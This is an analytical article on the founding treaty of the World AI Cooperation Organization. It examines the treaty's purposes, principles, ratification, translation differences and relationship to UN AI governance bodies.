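# The founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization: its purposes, principles, governance and duties of members

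## What was signed in Shanghai and how much of it is public

The founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is a treaty that 29 countries signed in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The treaty creates an intergovernmental organization with its own organs and legal existence. WAICO is separate from the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC), a yearly event in Shanghai where China first proposed WAICO and later announced it.

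Most of the signatories are developing countries. Thirteen of the 29 are in Asia (including Russia), ten in Africa, four in Latin America and two in Europe, according to the membership list in SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, an undated note from a European project that keeps a standardization expert in China. Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa signed, but the United States, Japan, India and the members of the European Union did not.

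The fullest legal account of the treaty so far is by Magliveras (2026), a professor of public international law at the University of the Aegean in Greece. On his reading, WAICO is limited to the civilian domain, where it is to widen access to AI, help countries build their own capacity, coordinate policies and technical standards, and address AI's risks collectively. A Council makes the decisions and a Secretariat supports it.

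### From proposal to signature

China proposed and prepared the organization and hosted the signing. Premier Li Qiang announced the proposal on 26 July 2025 in a speech at the opening of that year's WAIC. China Daily, in *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025), described it as part of an effort to make the development and governance of AI "open, inclusive and equitable". SESEC traces the idea to the Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of principles that China issued in 2023, and highlights two of them: respect for national sovereignty in the use of AI, and AI as a global public good under the United Nations.

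President Xi Jinping backed the plan on 1 November 2025 in Gyeongju, South Korea, at the leaders' meeting of APEC, a forum of Pacific Rim economies. Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) recounts that appearance and the next public step, a press conference in Beijing on 17 June 2026 for a government white paper on global governance, where China announced that preparations for WAICO were speeding up. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, reported that the organization was a response to a call from the developing countries of Asia, Africa, Latin America and the Pacific, often called the Global South, to close the gap in digital and AI technology.

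The signing took place 29 days later. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China. Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan sent deputy prime ministers, Indonesia sent a coordinating minister, and Russia sent a deputy chief of staff from the president's office. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, attended as a guest.

On 17 July Xi opened the 2026 WAIC and announced that WAICO had come into being. He told the conference that it would be "an important milestone in the history of AI development", according to Daily News' *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Magliveras reports that more than 100 countries had representatives at the event, so a large majority of the countries represented had not signed the agreement the day before.

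The "first" in that headline is accurate if it means the first standing organization for AI with its own treaty, open to any state in the world. The Council of Europe, a human rights organization of European states, concluded an earlier treaty on AI in 2024, but it created no comparable organization. SESEC compares WAICO to the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, an earlier international grouping with ties to the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. That partnership began with a joint declaration rather than a treaty.

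### How a founding treaty works

A treaty of this kind contains several sorts of provision, and only some of them require anything of the countries that join. Suppose neighbouring states set up a commission on livestock disease. Its purpose might be to reduce outbreaks. Equal treatment of large and small members would be a principle, which is a standard for how the commission acts. Running courses for veterinarians would be a function, which is an activity the treaty assigns to the commission. None of these provisions would require a member government to do anything.

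An obligation is different, and the wording usually shows it. The Animal Production and Health Commission for Asia and the Pacific (APHCA) is a body of roughly this type under the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). In FAO's *APHCA Agreement*, the members "undertake to designate one or more national authorities" to carry out the agreement and to send in periodic reports. A member breaks the treaty if it designates no authority, but not if its cattle fall ill.

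When reading any clause of the WAICO agreement, it helps to check who the subject of the sentence is. According to Magliveras, Article 2 sets out the purposes and Article 3 the functions, and the two arguably overlap. For example, expanding international cooperation on AI is a purpose, while enhancing international cooperation on capacity building (training, equipment, shared technology and advice that help a country develop and use AI itself) is a function. The overlap makes little practical difference to a member state, because both describe what WAICO is for or what it does. Purposes still have legal weight, because lawyers interpret a treaty's unclear terms in the light of its object and purpose, and an organization that acts far outside its purposes can be accused of exceeding its powers.

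The agreement requires ratification, so signing it settles the text and shows that a government intends to go further, but does not yet bind the country to its terms. In the meantime, the signatory has one modest duty under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement that codifies most treaty law. It must not act in a way that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose.

Ratification, which follows signing, is the act by which a state agrees to be bound, often after a vote at home. The NPC Standing Committee, the standing body of China's legislature, ratified the agreement on 6 November, after a government representative had signed it on 16 July (*全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定*, 2026).

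Article 15, as Magliveras reports it, requires three ratifications before the treaty enters into force and binds the states that have ratified it. The press reports of 16 July therefore described 29 "founding members" of an organization that did not yet exist in law. By 9 November the same label covered 38 countries. That day, a Foreign Ministry spokesman described China as the first to ratify, according to *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua.

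### How the text came out

On the night of the signing, the public accounts of the agreement contained one sentence of substance. Xinhua published it in Chinese at 21:48 (冯 and 唐, 2026, *成立世界人工智能合作组织协定签署仪式在上海举行*) and in English at 22:45 (*29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026), and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its own English version at 23:55 (*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). All three describe WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organization, give its guiding ideas and aim, and say that its headquarters will be in Shanghai. None reproduces an article of the treaty, so readers could not learn from them that WAICO has a Council, how the Council votes, who pays for the organization, or how a country can leave.

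More details were circulating by the next day, at least near the signatory governments. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) is a notice dated 17 July from the Regional Commonwealth in the field of Communications (RCC), which brings together communications authorities of former Soviet states. Six RCC members had signed the agreement. The notice mentions common technical standards, interoperability (the ability of different systems to work together) and support for an open-source ecosystem. The official sentence contains none of these, but all three match Article 3 as Magliveras later described it. The most likely explanation is that someone at the RCC had the text, or a briefing based on it, within a day.

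On 19 July, 孙 and 周 (2026), again writing for Xinhua, listed subjects that the agreement covers, including its purposes, basic principles, functions, structure, decision-making procedures and membership. Their article, *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作*, did not set out the provisions themselves. It also reported an assurance, without naming the person who gave it, that joining would not affect a country's cooperation with others and would bring no "unnecessary" constraints on its AI development. The assurance may be accurate, but it is weak evidence of what members have to do, because a host country looking for more members would want people to hear it, and the word "unnecessary" leaves open which constraints might be considered necessary.

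The operative terms reached a wider public over the following weeks. SESEC's note, written after membership had reached 37, outlines the Council and the Secretariat. It cites a page under the agreement's full English title on the Digital Watch Observatory, a website that tracks digital policy. Magliveras published his commentary on 24 August, with article numbers and some direct quotation. The two evidently relied on the same English wording, since both say that WAICO works toward an "open, fair, just and non-discriminatory environment" for AI development and promotes AI that is "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy". Neither phrase appears in the official accounts of 16 July. An English text was therefore in public use by late August. Xinhua published China's ratification decision in November as a single sentence, without the treaty text.

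Magliveras cites enough articles to show most of the treaty's order. Article 2 sets out the purposes, Article 3 the functions, and Article 5 names the organs. Article 6 covers the Council, and Article 7 covers its sessions and decisions. Article 9 deals with finances, Article 10 with membership, Article 15 with entry into force, and Article 17 with withdrawal. The agreement therefore has at least seventeen articles, though he does not give a total.

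He does not discuss Articles 1, 4, 8, 11 to 14 or 16. Article 8 comes between the articles on the Council and the budget, which would be a natural place for the Secretariat. The "basic principles" in Xinhua's list could be in Article 4, in the preamble or in Article 2. Founding treaties also tend to have clauses on amendments, disputes and the legal immunities of staff, and these could all be in the articles he does not discuss. Those articles could also include a duty on members, so we cannot conclude from a commentary of a few pages that the treaty lacks one.

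### The official sentence in Chinese and English

The summary released on the night of the signing is still the most widely repeated account of WAICO's purposes and principles. Its Chinese and English versions differ slightly.

| Chinese, in 冯 and 唐 | English, from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs | English, from Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| 遵循《联合国宪章》宗旨 | "follows the purposes of the UN Charter" | "uphold the purposes of the UN Charter" |
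| 秉持共商共建共享理念 | "extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits" | "extensive consultation and joint contribution for shared benefit" |
| 坚持以人为本原则 | "the people-centered principle" | "a people-centered approach" |
| 确保人工智能朝着有益、安全、公平方向健康有序发展 | "development of artificial intelligence in a beneficial, safe and fair direction" | "ensuring that AI is beneficial, safe and fair" |

The versions differ most in the last row. In the Chinese and the ministry's English, WAICO aims to ensure that AI develops in a certain direction. In Xinhua's English, it aims to ensure that AI *is* beneficial, safe and fair. That is a much stronger promise, because an organization can push development in a good direction while many systems remain unsafe. The ministry's English is the closer translation, and the stronger promise comes from Xinhua's paraphrase.

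Both English versions use "fair", but the Chinese word, 公平, can also mean "equitable". To people who work on AI, "fair" often suggests a system that does not disadvantage people by sex or race, whereas "equitable" suggests a reasonable division of benefits, here between countries. Magliveras's account of Article 2 supports the second sense. There, "fair" describes the environment in which AI develops, alongside "open" and "non-discriminatory", and a separate purpose is to bridge the divide in access to AI. If the official sentence condenses those purposes, it mainly concerns fairness between countries, and it would be a mistake to cite it as a commitment on algorithmic bias.

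The official English for 以人为本 is "people-centered", but Magliveras and SESEC both write "human-centric", presumably from the English text they had. "Human-centric" fits the Chinese slightly better, because the phrase contains 人, a person or human being, and not 人民, "the people" as a political body. It is also a familiar term in European AI policy, where it is associated with individual rights. "People-centered" carries less of that association. The Chinese sentence labels this idea a principle (原则), as does the ministry, but Magliveras reports it as part of the first purpose in Article 2. It may well appear in both places.

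The wordings also differ in two smaller ways. First, the official sentence refers only to the *purposes* of the UN Charter, while SESEC has "purposes and principles" and the RCC has only "principles". The Charter sets these out in separate articles, and the article on principles covers the sovereign equality of states and bars the UN from intervening in their domestic affairs. Second, 安全 means both "safe" and "secure". The official English has only "safe", while the wording that Magliveras and SESEC share has both.

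How much this matters in law depends on the treaty's authentic languages, those in which its text is legally definitive. Neither Magliveras nor SESEC names them. Under the Vienna Convention, authentic versions in different languages normally have equal authority, and lawyers presume that their terms mean the same thing. If Chinese and English are both authentic, a dispute over "human-centric" would have to begin by reconciling it with the Chinese term. If only one is authentic, the other version is a translation, even if it looks official. The press summaries of 16 July are not treaty text in either language.

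## An independent organization guided by the UN Charter

The official sentence opens with the UN Charter, the 1945 treaty that founded the United Nations. Nearly every state has already accepted the Charter, so this clause adds no new duties for the countries that join WAICO. Article 103 of the Charter gives a UN member's duties under it priority over those under any other treaty, which would include the WAICO agreement. The clause matters more for WAICO itself, because only states can join the UN and an organization normally takes on the Charter's standards through its own founding treaty.

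### The four purposes

Article 1 of the United Nations Charter (1945) lists four purposes for the UN. The first is to maintain international peace and security through collective action against threats and the peaceful settlement of disputes. The second is to develop friendly relations among nations, based on equal rights and the self-determination of peoples. The third is to bring about cooperation on economic, social, cultural and humanitarian problems, and to promote respect for human rights. The fourth is to be a centre where nations harmonize their actions toward these ends.

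Article 3 of the agreement limits WAICO to civilian AI, so peace and security have little bearing on it. Military AI remains a matter for the UN. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council on 24 November 2026 that today's wars had become proving grounds for AI-enabled targeting. He again urged states to negotiate a binding treaty on lethal autonomous weapons.

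Most of WAICO's own purposes, such as closing the gap in access to AI, fit under economic and social cooperation. Human rights are harder to place. *WAICO emerges* (Hárs, 2026), written two days after the signing, observed that none of the statements on WAICO had discussed human rights, unless one stretches "safe use of AI" to cover them. Hárs, who teaches international law in Hungary, did not have the treaty text. If the agreement adopts the Charter's purposes, it includes human rights by reference, because they are part of Article 1 of the Charter. A member that wanted WAICO to study how facial recognition affects public protest could cite that article. Another member could reply, probably with the stronger argument, that a general reference to the Charter adds nothing to the list of functions in Article 3 of the agreement.

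### Whether the principles are included

Article 2 of the United Nations Charter sets out the principles by which the UN and its members are to act. The UN rests on the "sovereign equality" of its members, meaning that Laos has the same legal standing as China. Members must carry out their Charter obligations in good faith, settle disputes peacefully and refrain from the threat or use of force. The article's last principle bars the UN from intervening in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction, except when the Security Council takes enforcement measures.

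The official summary leaves these principles out, but the agreement itself probably covers them. SESEC, which evidently drew on the English text, has the phrase "purposes and principles". So does the longest list of WAICO's guiding principles in circulation, in BRICS Africa Channel's *2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference High Level Meeting on Global AI Governance*. Three days after the signing, 孙 and 周 also used the full phrase (宗旨和原则), though they were describing WAICO's planned work and not the treaty. *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization*, from CADE, a civil-society project on digital governance, attributes the full phrase to the agreement. It is weaker evidence because it relies on Xinhua for its account of the signing, and Xinhua's English report had only "purposes".

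Whoever wrote the summary most likely shortened a stock phrase, as Chinese officials do elsewhere. In *President Xi Jinping Meets with United Nations Secretary General António Guterres* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Xi explains that upholding principles means "honoring the purposes of the U.N. Charter". He says this just after calling for respect for every country's sovereignty and territorial integrity, which is the subject of Article 2. China regularly relies on that article in its diplomacy and would have had little reason to leave it out of a treaty it prepared.

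In practice the difference may be small. The Charter's rule of non-intervention restrains the UN, so it would presumably restrain WAICO too. A member could cite the rule against a Council statement criticizing the member's AI law, or against an inspection of the systems its police use. But none of the six functions Magliveras lists includes inspection, so a member could object to an inspection on that ground alone.

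### Sovereignty and the diversity of civilizations

According to BRICS Africa Channel, WAICO's principles also include equality, multilateralism and "respecting the sovereignty of countries and the diversity of civilizations". SESEC gives a shorter version of the quoted phrase. Magliveras does not report sovereignty or diversity in Articles 2 and 3, so they are probably in the preamble or in an article that he does not discuss. Their location makes some legal difference, because a preamble helps lawyers interpret the rest of a treaty, whereas an article on principles would directly govern how the Council and the Secretariat act.

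Applied to AI, sovereignty means each government decides which systems to allow and how to regulate them. China stressed this from the start. Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025* reports that, under the original proposal, each member could develop AI in line with its own circumstances. The idea appeals to small countries that want training or computing power without having to adopt the donor's laws. Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, told the Shanghai conference that he wanted an AI future "respectful of national sovereignty", as Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reported.

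Michael Caster heads the China program at the free-expression group ARTICLE 19. In *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection by three experts published by CEIAS, a Slovak think tank on Asia, he argues that China's multilateralism rests on "cyber sovereignty", a model of digital governance that in practice operates free of international human rights law. A reference to sovereignty cannot legally release a country from human rights treaties it has ratified, but Caster is worried about practice, where he writes that cyber sovereignty means deference to state control of information.

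The phrase about civilizations echoes the Global Civilization Initiative and does not come from the Charter. Xi launched the initiative in 2023, calling on countries to respect the diversity of civilizations and not to impose their own values or models on others. For AI, the phrase could support uncontroversial goals, such as systems that work well in Amharic or Lao. Guterres made a similar point in Shanghai when he said that countries should be able to shape AI with their own data and in their own languages. But a government could also use the phrase to reject a standard, such as one on political censorship by chatbots, as a foreign value.

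### What "independent" means

The official summary calls WAICO "independent", which in law means that it is separate from the UN. The UN General Assembly cannot instruct it, the UN does not fund it, and UN members do not automatically belong to it. Guterres's presence at the signing had no legal effect. Independence from the UN does not mean that WAICO will be independent of its host, and Magliveras describes WAICO as a project "devised and so far executed by one state".

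Some organizations with their own treaties, members and budgets are nevertheless part of the wider UN system. These are the specialized agencies, such as the World Health Organization. Articles 57 and 63 of the Charter set out how a body becomes one:

1. Governments create it by an agreement among themselves.
2. Its founding treaty gives it wide international responsibilities in an economic, social, cultural, educational, health or related field.
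3. It concludes an agreement with the UN's Economic and Social Council that defines the relationship.
4. The General Assembly approves that agreement.

The Economic and Social Council may then coordinate the agency's work with that of other agencies through consultation and recommendations. WAICO meets the first condition and arguably the second. It has not taken the other two steps, so it is not a specialized agency. It could become one later, as the World Tourism Organization did in 2003 after operating outside the UN for decades.

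Magliveras reports that WAICO's functions under Article 3 include promoting global AI governance and convergence with the "process within the U.N. framework", and cooperating with other international organizations. The first function gives WAICO a treaty basis for aligning its work with the UN's, but in Magliveras's account it does not oblige WAICO to report to the UN or give UN decisions priority where the two differ. The second function is looser. 孙 and 周 reported that WAICO's members would "explore" (探讨) cooperation with the UN and other bodies, which suggests that no arrangement existed in July. The UN could become an observer at WAICO if the Council agreed.

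The articles that Magliveras leaves out seem unlikely to contain a stronger link to the UN. He is a professor of international law and devotes a section to WAICO's purposes, functions and relationship with the UN, so he would almost certainly have mentioned a clause that required a formal agreement between them.

### The UN's own AI bodies

By the time the agreement was signed, the UN had two new bodies for AI, both of which originated in the Global Digital Compact. UN members adopted the Compact in September 2024 as an annex to a broader declaration, the Pact for the Future. It is a political commitment rather than a treaty. Its aims are to close digital divides, widen access to the digital economy, protect human rights online, improve data governance and strengthen international cooperation on AI.

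In August 2025 the General Assembly set the terms for the two bodies in resolution 79/325. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is a group of experts that assesses the evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting where governments and others discuss policy.

| | Created by | Who takes part | Main task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific Panel | General Assembly resolution | Experts acting in a personal capacity | Assess AI's opportunities, risks and impacts |
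| Global Dialogue | General Assembly resolution | All UN members, with companies, academics and civil society | Discuss how to govern AI |
| WAICO | Treaty | States that join | Build capacity, match supply with demand, align policies and standards |

The Dialogue held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, ten days before the signing in Shanghai. The Panel presented a preliminary report there, warning that safeguards were not keeping pace with AI's capabilities, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). In June, the Panel had warned that AI could do catastrophic damage, either by itself or when used by people who mean harm, according to *From AI to ‘killer robots’* by the UN's regional information centre (UNRIC).

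Neither body runs training programs or supplies technology, so most of WAICO's practical work would not duplicate theirs. The overlap is in governance, where Article 3 lets WAICO align "governance rules and technical standards" among its members, while the Dialogue is supposed to be where all countries discuss such rules. In November Guterres told the Security Council that countries should use the Dialogue and the Panel to agree on common baselines for the most advanced AI systems and common methods of checking their risks. He also wanted a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, with independent oversight.

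Magliveras argues that the UN's AI initiatives cannot produce binding law, and that this makes WAICO more important. He questions how the UN could leave WAICO out of the Dialogue if WAICO produced binding rules. He also suggests that WAICO's work would be central if the UN asked the Panel to draft a legal instrument. The point about the Dialogue is plausible, but the one about the Panel is less so, because the General Assembly set up the Panel to assess evidence, not to write law.

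WAICO's connection with the Compact is looser than Chinese accounts might suggest. 孙 and 周 listed carrying out the Compact among the organization's three priorities, as did SESEC, but Magliveras mentions no reference to it in Articles 2 or 3. It may therefore be a plan for WAICO's work rather than a term of the treaty. The functions Magliveras lists cover the Compact's aims of access, capacity and cooperation on AI, but not its aim of protecting human rights online.

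### Guterres in Shanghai

Guterres spoke at the opening of the WAIC on 17 July, the day after the signing. He called China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative a strong message of commitment and leadership, and said WAICO was "its natural development". Chinese media repeated the phrase widely. The phrase is friendly, but it describes where WAICO came from and does not commit the UN to working with it.

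The rest of the speech, which the UN published as Guterres (2026), *Technology that will shape the future of humanity*, was mostly about the UN's own efforts. He said every nation needed a seat at the table, and that "the table has now been built through the Global Dialogue on AI Governance". He asked for support for two more UN projects to help developing countries build AI capacity. One is a network of centres, for which more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated institutions. The other is a Global Fund for AI, on which he would soon make recommendations. He also called for common approaches to testing and risk assessment, and for governance that is "inclusive, networked, and anchored in international law", where "networked" allows for organizations outside the UN.

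China's record of Guterres's private meeting with Foreign Minister Wang Yi that day reports stronger support. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi Meets with U.N. Secretary-General António Guterres* (2026), Guterres "spoke highly" of the initiative to establish WAICO and said that the UN was ready to "support the WAICO in playing an important role". Governments write these records to serve their own interests, and the speech that the UN published contains nothing as strong. Hárs concluded the next day that Guterres had avoided an explicit endorsement, which is a fair reading of the speech, but if the Chinese record is accurate, he gave one in private.

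### Supplement or rival

China has consistently presented WAICO as helping the UN. In 2025 it called the proposed body a "useful supplement" to the UN and other existing mechanisms, according to Pandaily. At the July meeting, Wang Yi told Guterres that one of WAICO's three purposes was to support the UN in its "primary role" on AI.

*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by a UN advisory body, examined seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries belonged to none of them, while seven countries belonged to all. This is a good argument for an organization that any state can join, but less of an argument for one outside the UN, because the Global Dialogue is now open to all 118 countries too. The stronger case for WAICO is that poor countries need equipment and training as well as a place to talk. Some UN officials welcome the help. Golestan Radwan,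 chief digital officer of the UN Environment Programme, said in Shanghai that more cooperation on AI was "definitely needed" and that her agency was ready to get involved, though she added that the UN also had a lot to contribute (quoted in Wu (2026), *World AI Conference*).

Critics point to China's record of building institutions alongside existing ones. Hárs compares WAICO with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank and the New Development Bank, which China helped create because Western governments would not give up their leading positions in the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. But he notes an important difference, since no global organization for regulating AI existed for WAICO to copy. He thinks China created WAICO because countries disagree too much about AI for a UN-level organization to be likely soon.

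In Caster's version of the criticism, WAICO could get governments used to China's approach, which they could then promote in more influential bodies, without WAICO having to replace anything. He adds that, within the UN system, China favors the parts of the Global Digital Compact that leave decisions to governments over forums such as the Internet Governance Forum, where companies and civil groups also take part. A membership limited to states would fit that preference.

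Veronika Blablová, a research fellow at CEIAS, doubts that WAICO will shape principles directly. She sees it mostly as a container for projects that China already runs with individual countries, but expects it to give China "a standing constituency for its UN positions". The 38 founding members make up about a fifth of the UN's membership, which is far too few to carry a General Assembly vote but enough to influence a negotiation if they arrive with an agreed text.

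WAICO and the UN are most likely to duplicate each other's work directly in capacity building. It is a treaty function and a first priority for WAICO, and Guterres's network and proposed fund have the same aim and would serve many of the same countries. China is involved in both efforts, since it has nominated a centre to the UN network. It could link them by running WAICO's courses through that centre. If it keeps them apart, developing countries would have to deal with two sets of applications, donors and reports.

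## Consultation, joint contribution, shared benefit and the people-centered approach

Besides the UN Charter, the official sentence names two principles to guide WAICO. One is 共商共建共享, which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs translates as "extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits". The other is 以人为本, the people-centered approach. Chinese leaders used both phrases long before they proposed an AI organization, and neither has an agreed meaning in international law.

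In the Chinese sentence, the word "principle" applies only to the people-centered approach. The three-part phrase is called a 理念, an idea or outlook, which the ministry translates as "vision".

### From the Belt and Road to AI

共商共建共享 literally means "discuss together, build together, enjoy together". Xi Jinping explained each part in June 2014, when he spoke to Arab ministers in Beijing about the Belt and Road, China's program of ports, railways and other infrastructure abroad. Discussing together meant pooling ideas so that projects took account of both sides' interests. Building together meant each side would do what it was best at. Enjoying together meant the results should reach ordinary Chinese and Arab people more fairly.

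The phrase then moved from speeches into official documents. It appears in the Chinese government's 2015 plan for the Belt and Road, *Vision and Actions*, translated as "jointly built through consultation to meet the interests of all". In October 2017 the Communist Party added it to its constitution, where the English version is "achieving shared growth through discussion and collaboration". The current translation is closer to the Chinese, but "joint contribution" can mislead because "contributions" usually means membership dues in international organizations, while 共建 refers only to building something together.

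By then Xi was also applying the phrase to global governance in general. In September 2017 the UN General Assembly included a version of it in a resolution on the UN's role in global economic governance. The resolution was a recommendation and gave no government a specific task.

Some governments have resisted similar Chinese wording at the UN. In March 2018 the United States cast the only vote against a Chinese resolution on "mutually beneficial cooperation" in the Human Rights Council. Its delegate argued that such feel-good language helped autocratic states at the expense of people whose rights they had to respect. In 2020 the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and India objected to the words "common future" in a draft declaration for the UN's 75th anniversary because they found them too close to one of Xi's slogans. Neither dispute was about the three-part phrase itself,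 but the same worry applies to it, because a slogan that enters enough UN texts begins to look like language every country has agreed on.

Xi brought the phrase into AI policy in October 2023, when he announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at a Belt and Road forum in Beijing. The Initiative proposes that all countries, whatever their size or social system, have equal rights to develop and use AI, and it opposes exclusive groups and technological monopolies that hold others back. It also supports testing AI systems according to their level of risk, protecting personal data, avoiding discrimination and giving developing countries a larger say. China still uses the Initiative as a statement of policy, and submitted the text to a UN commission on science and technology for a meeting in Geneva in November 2025 (China, 2025).

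The Initiative invites governments, companies, research institutes, civil organizations and individuals to work on AI governance in the spirit of consultation, joint contribution and shared benefit (共商共建共享), whereas only states can join WAICO. The Initiative also supports discussions within the UN framework on an international institution to govern AI, but China later founded one, WAICO, outside the UN.

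### Who is consulted, who contributes and who benefits

Consultation on the treaty itself was limited. Hárs wrote two days after the signing that the text had circulated only among the states invited to join in the first round. Other governments, companies and civil groups therefore had no text to comment on. Without published drafts, outsiders cannot tell whether the other 28 signatories changed much of what China proposed.

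The phrase 共商 (consultation) covers both weak and strong forms of consultation. Suppose the Secretariat proposes a common technical standard for medical AI. In the weak form, it would send the draft to members and invite comments. In the strong form, it could not issue the standard until the countries that would use it had agreed. Once WAICO is running, how much influence consultation gives members will depend largely on the Council's voting rules.

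Joint contribution is harder to picture, because WAICO's members are so unequal. SESEC notes that most have limited technological capabilities. China has most of the group's advanced models and computing power, and probably most of the money, although Veronika Blablová pointed out in the CEIAS collection that little was known about WAICO's funding. Other members can often offer data, local expertise and a place to test AI. 孙 and 周 reported for Xinhua that WAICO would match supply with demand and combine the strengths of different countries, which suggests that its planners have such exchanges in mind.

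Take a project to build a speech system for rural clinics in Ethiopia. Ethiopian hospitals supply recordings in Amharic and nurses test the system, while a Chinese company supplies the computing power and trains the model. All of them have contributed. Whether they share the benefit depends on terms that the phrase leaves open:

- Ethiopia might receive free use of the finished system, while the company keeps the model and sells it elsewhere.
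- The company might release the model openly, so that any member could use and modify it. That would help least in countries without the computers to run it.
- Ethiopia might own the recordings and receive a share of any revenue from them.

The benefits offered so far are simpler. They are gifts from China rather than returns on joint work, and China decides how large they are. According to Blablová, Xi announced that China would provide AI training and seminars to developing countries, set up cooperation centres with other regions and deploy an AI-powered weather warning system. CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), the introduction to a podcast from a security-studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, gives the number of training places as 5,000. Divided equally among the 36 countries other than China on SESEC's list of members, that would be about 139 each, which could make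 a real difference to Lesotho or Laos but much less to Indonesia.

The Belt and Road gives some reason for caution about the word "joint". Jonathan Hillman, then at the Washington think tank CSIS, told a US congressional commission in January 2018 that 89 percent of the contractors on Chinese-funded transport projects in his database were Chinese companies and fewer than 8 percent were local. AI projects need not follow the same pattern, since local engineers can adapt an open model far more cheaply than they can build a railway. But the figures show that one country's companies can do most of the building in a program whose official motto is 共建 ("joint contribution").

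### Whether any article makes it a rule

Treaties can make sharing benefits an obligation. Article 5 of the Nagoya Protocol, a 2010 treaty on genetic resources, does this. When a company develops a drug from a plant, the benefits "shall be shared in a fair and equitable way" with the country that provided the plant, on terms both sides agree to. A government can rely on that clause when it negotiates. A similar clause in the WAICO agreement could cover data and would give Ethiopia a legal claim in the speech system example.

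None of the articles that Magliveras describes contains such a clause or makes 共商共建共享 a rule for members. SESEC's summary, which draws on the English text, does not mention the phrase. Since Xinhua and the ministry both attribute it to the agreement, it is probably in the preamble or in an article that Magliveras does not discuss. Even in an article, the phrase would bind members only if the wording required them to do something, such as consult one another before the Council adopts a standard.

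The phrase could still have some legal use. A member that learned of a new WAICO standard only on the day of the vote could argue that the Secretariat had ignored one of the organization's guiding ideas. That might be a persuasive argument for postponing the vote, but it would be unlikely to invalidate the standard unless the Council had also broken its rules of procedure.

### "People-centered" in Chinese policy

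The phrase 以人为本 means roughly "taking people as the root". It appears in the *Guanzi*, a collection of ancient Chinese political writings, as advice to rulers that the state is secure if the root is in good order. People matter a great deal in that passage as the foundation of a strong state, but it does not describe claims they could make against the ruler.

Hu Jintao, then China's leader, made the phrase part of the Communist Party's development policy in 2003, partly to correct a narrow focus on economic growth. Xi's own slogan is 以人民为中心, "taking *the people* as the center". English translations of Chinese documents tend to render both as "people-centered", so readers can easily miss that WAICO's founders chose the older phrase. The older phrase is less partisan, because the Party claims to represent "the people" but not human beings in general.

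The people-centered approach in the 2023 Initiative aims to increase the common well-being of humanity, provided that it safeguards the security of society and respects humanity's "rights and interests" (权益). The term 权益 is broader than 人权, the usual Chinese term for human rights, and the Initiative attributes these rights and interests to humanity as a whole. Its points on personal data and discrimination protect individuals, but it does not specify what should happen when a system improves general well-being or security but harms particular people.

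Other international texts use similar words and connect them to human rights. At a UN summit in Geneva in 2003, governments including China's committed to a "people-centred, inclusive and development-oriented" information society that would uphold the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which the United States proposed in March 2024, lists "human-centric", the word SESEC and Magliveras use for WAICO, alongside full respect for human rights. These texts would be good precedents for a WAICO member that wanted to read the agreement as connected to human rights.

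### The OECD and Council of Europe texts

The best-known use of the idea in AI policy is in the OECD AI Principles of 2019, one of which was originally titled "Human-centred values and fairness". Under this principle, those who develop and operate AI should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values. These include freedom, dignity, individual autonomy, privacy and non-discrimination. In 2024 the OECD revised the text and added human rights and democratic values to the title. Its list of values focuses more on what each person is entitled to than the 2023 Initiative does, though it also mentions social justice.

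The OECD Principles are only a recommendation, but they have influence beyond the OECD. In June 2019 the G20 endorsed AI principles that took their passage on human-centred values almost word for word from the OECD. China, Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa belong to the G20 and signed the WAICO agreement. They have therefore already accepted, as a political commitment, a version of "human-centred" that expressly includes human rights and privacy. Their governments may not understand those terms as European governments do, but they could not easily argue that human rights and privacy fall outside the idea.

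The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2024) is a treaty that consists mostly of duties for its parties. Article 4 requires each country to have measures that keep AI consistent with its human rights obligations. Other articles cover dignity and individual autonomy, equality, privacy and risk management. Article 14, on remedies, requires authorities to document systems that could significantly affect human rights, give the people affected enough information to contest a decision, and let them complain.

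The convention also provides for consultation. Under Article 19, countries must seek to ensure that important questions about AI receive public discussion, "as appropriate", with different groups taking part, so a metro passenger could expect to have a say. In the WAICO phrase, consultation (共商) is presumably between governments, and the passenger would have a say only through a government representative in Shanghai.

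The convention is less strict than it may seem. It lets countries exempt activities that protect their national security, as long as these comply with international law, and it excludes national defence entirely. Phrases such as "as appropriate" also give governments a good deal of discretion. Article 4 relies on human rights that countries have already accepted elsewhere. Most WAICO members are parties to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main UN treaty on these rights, and remain bound by it whatever "people-centered" means. China signed the covenant in 1998 but has not ratified it.

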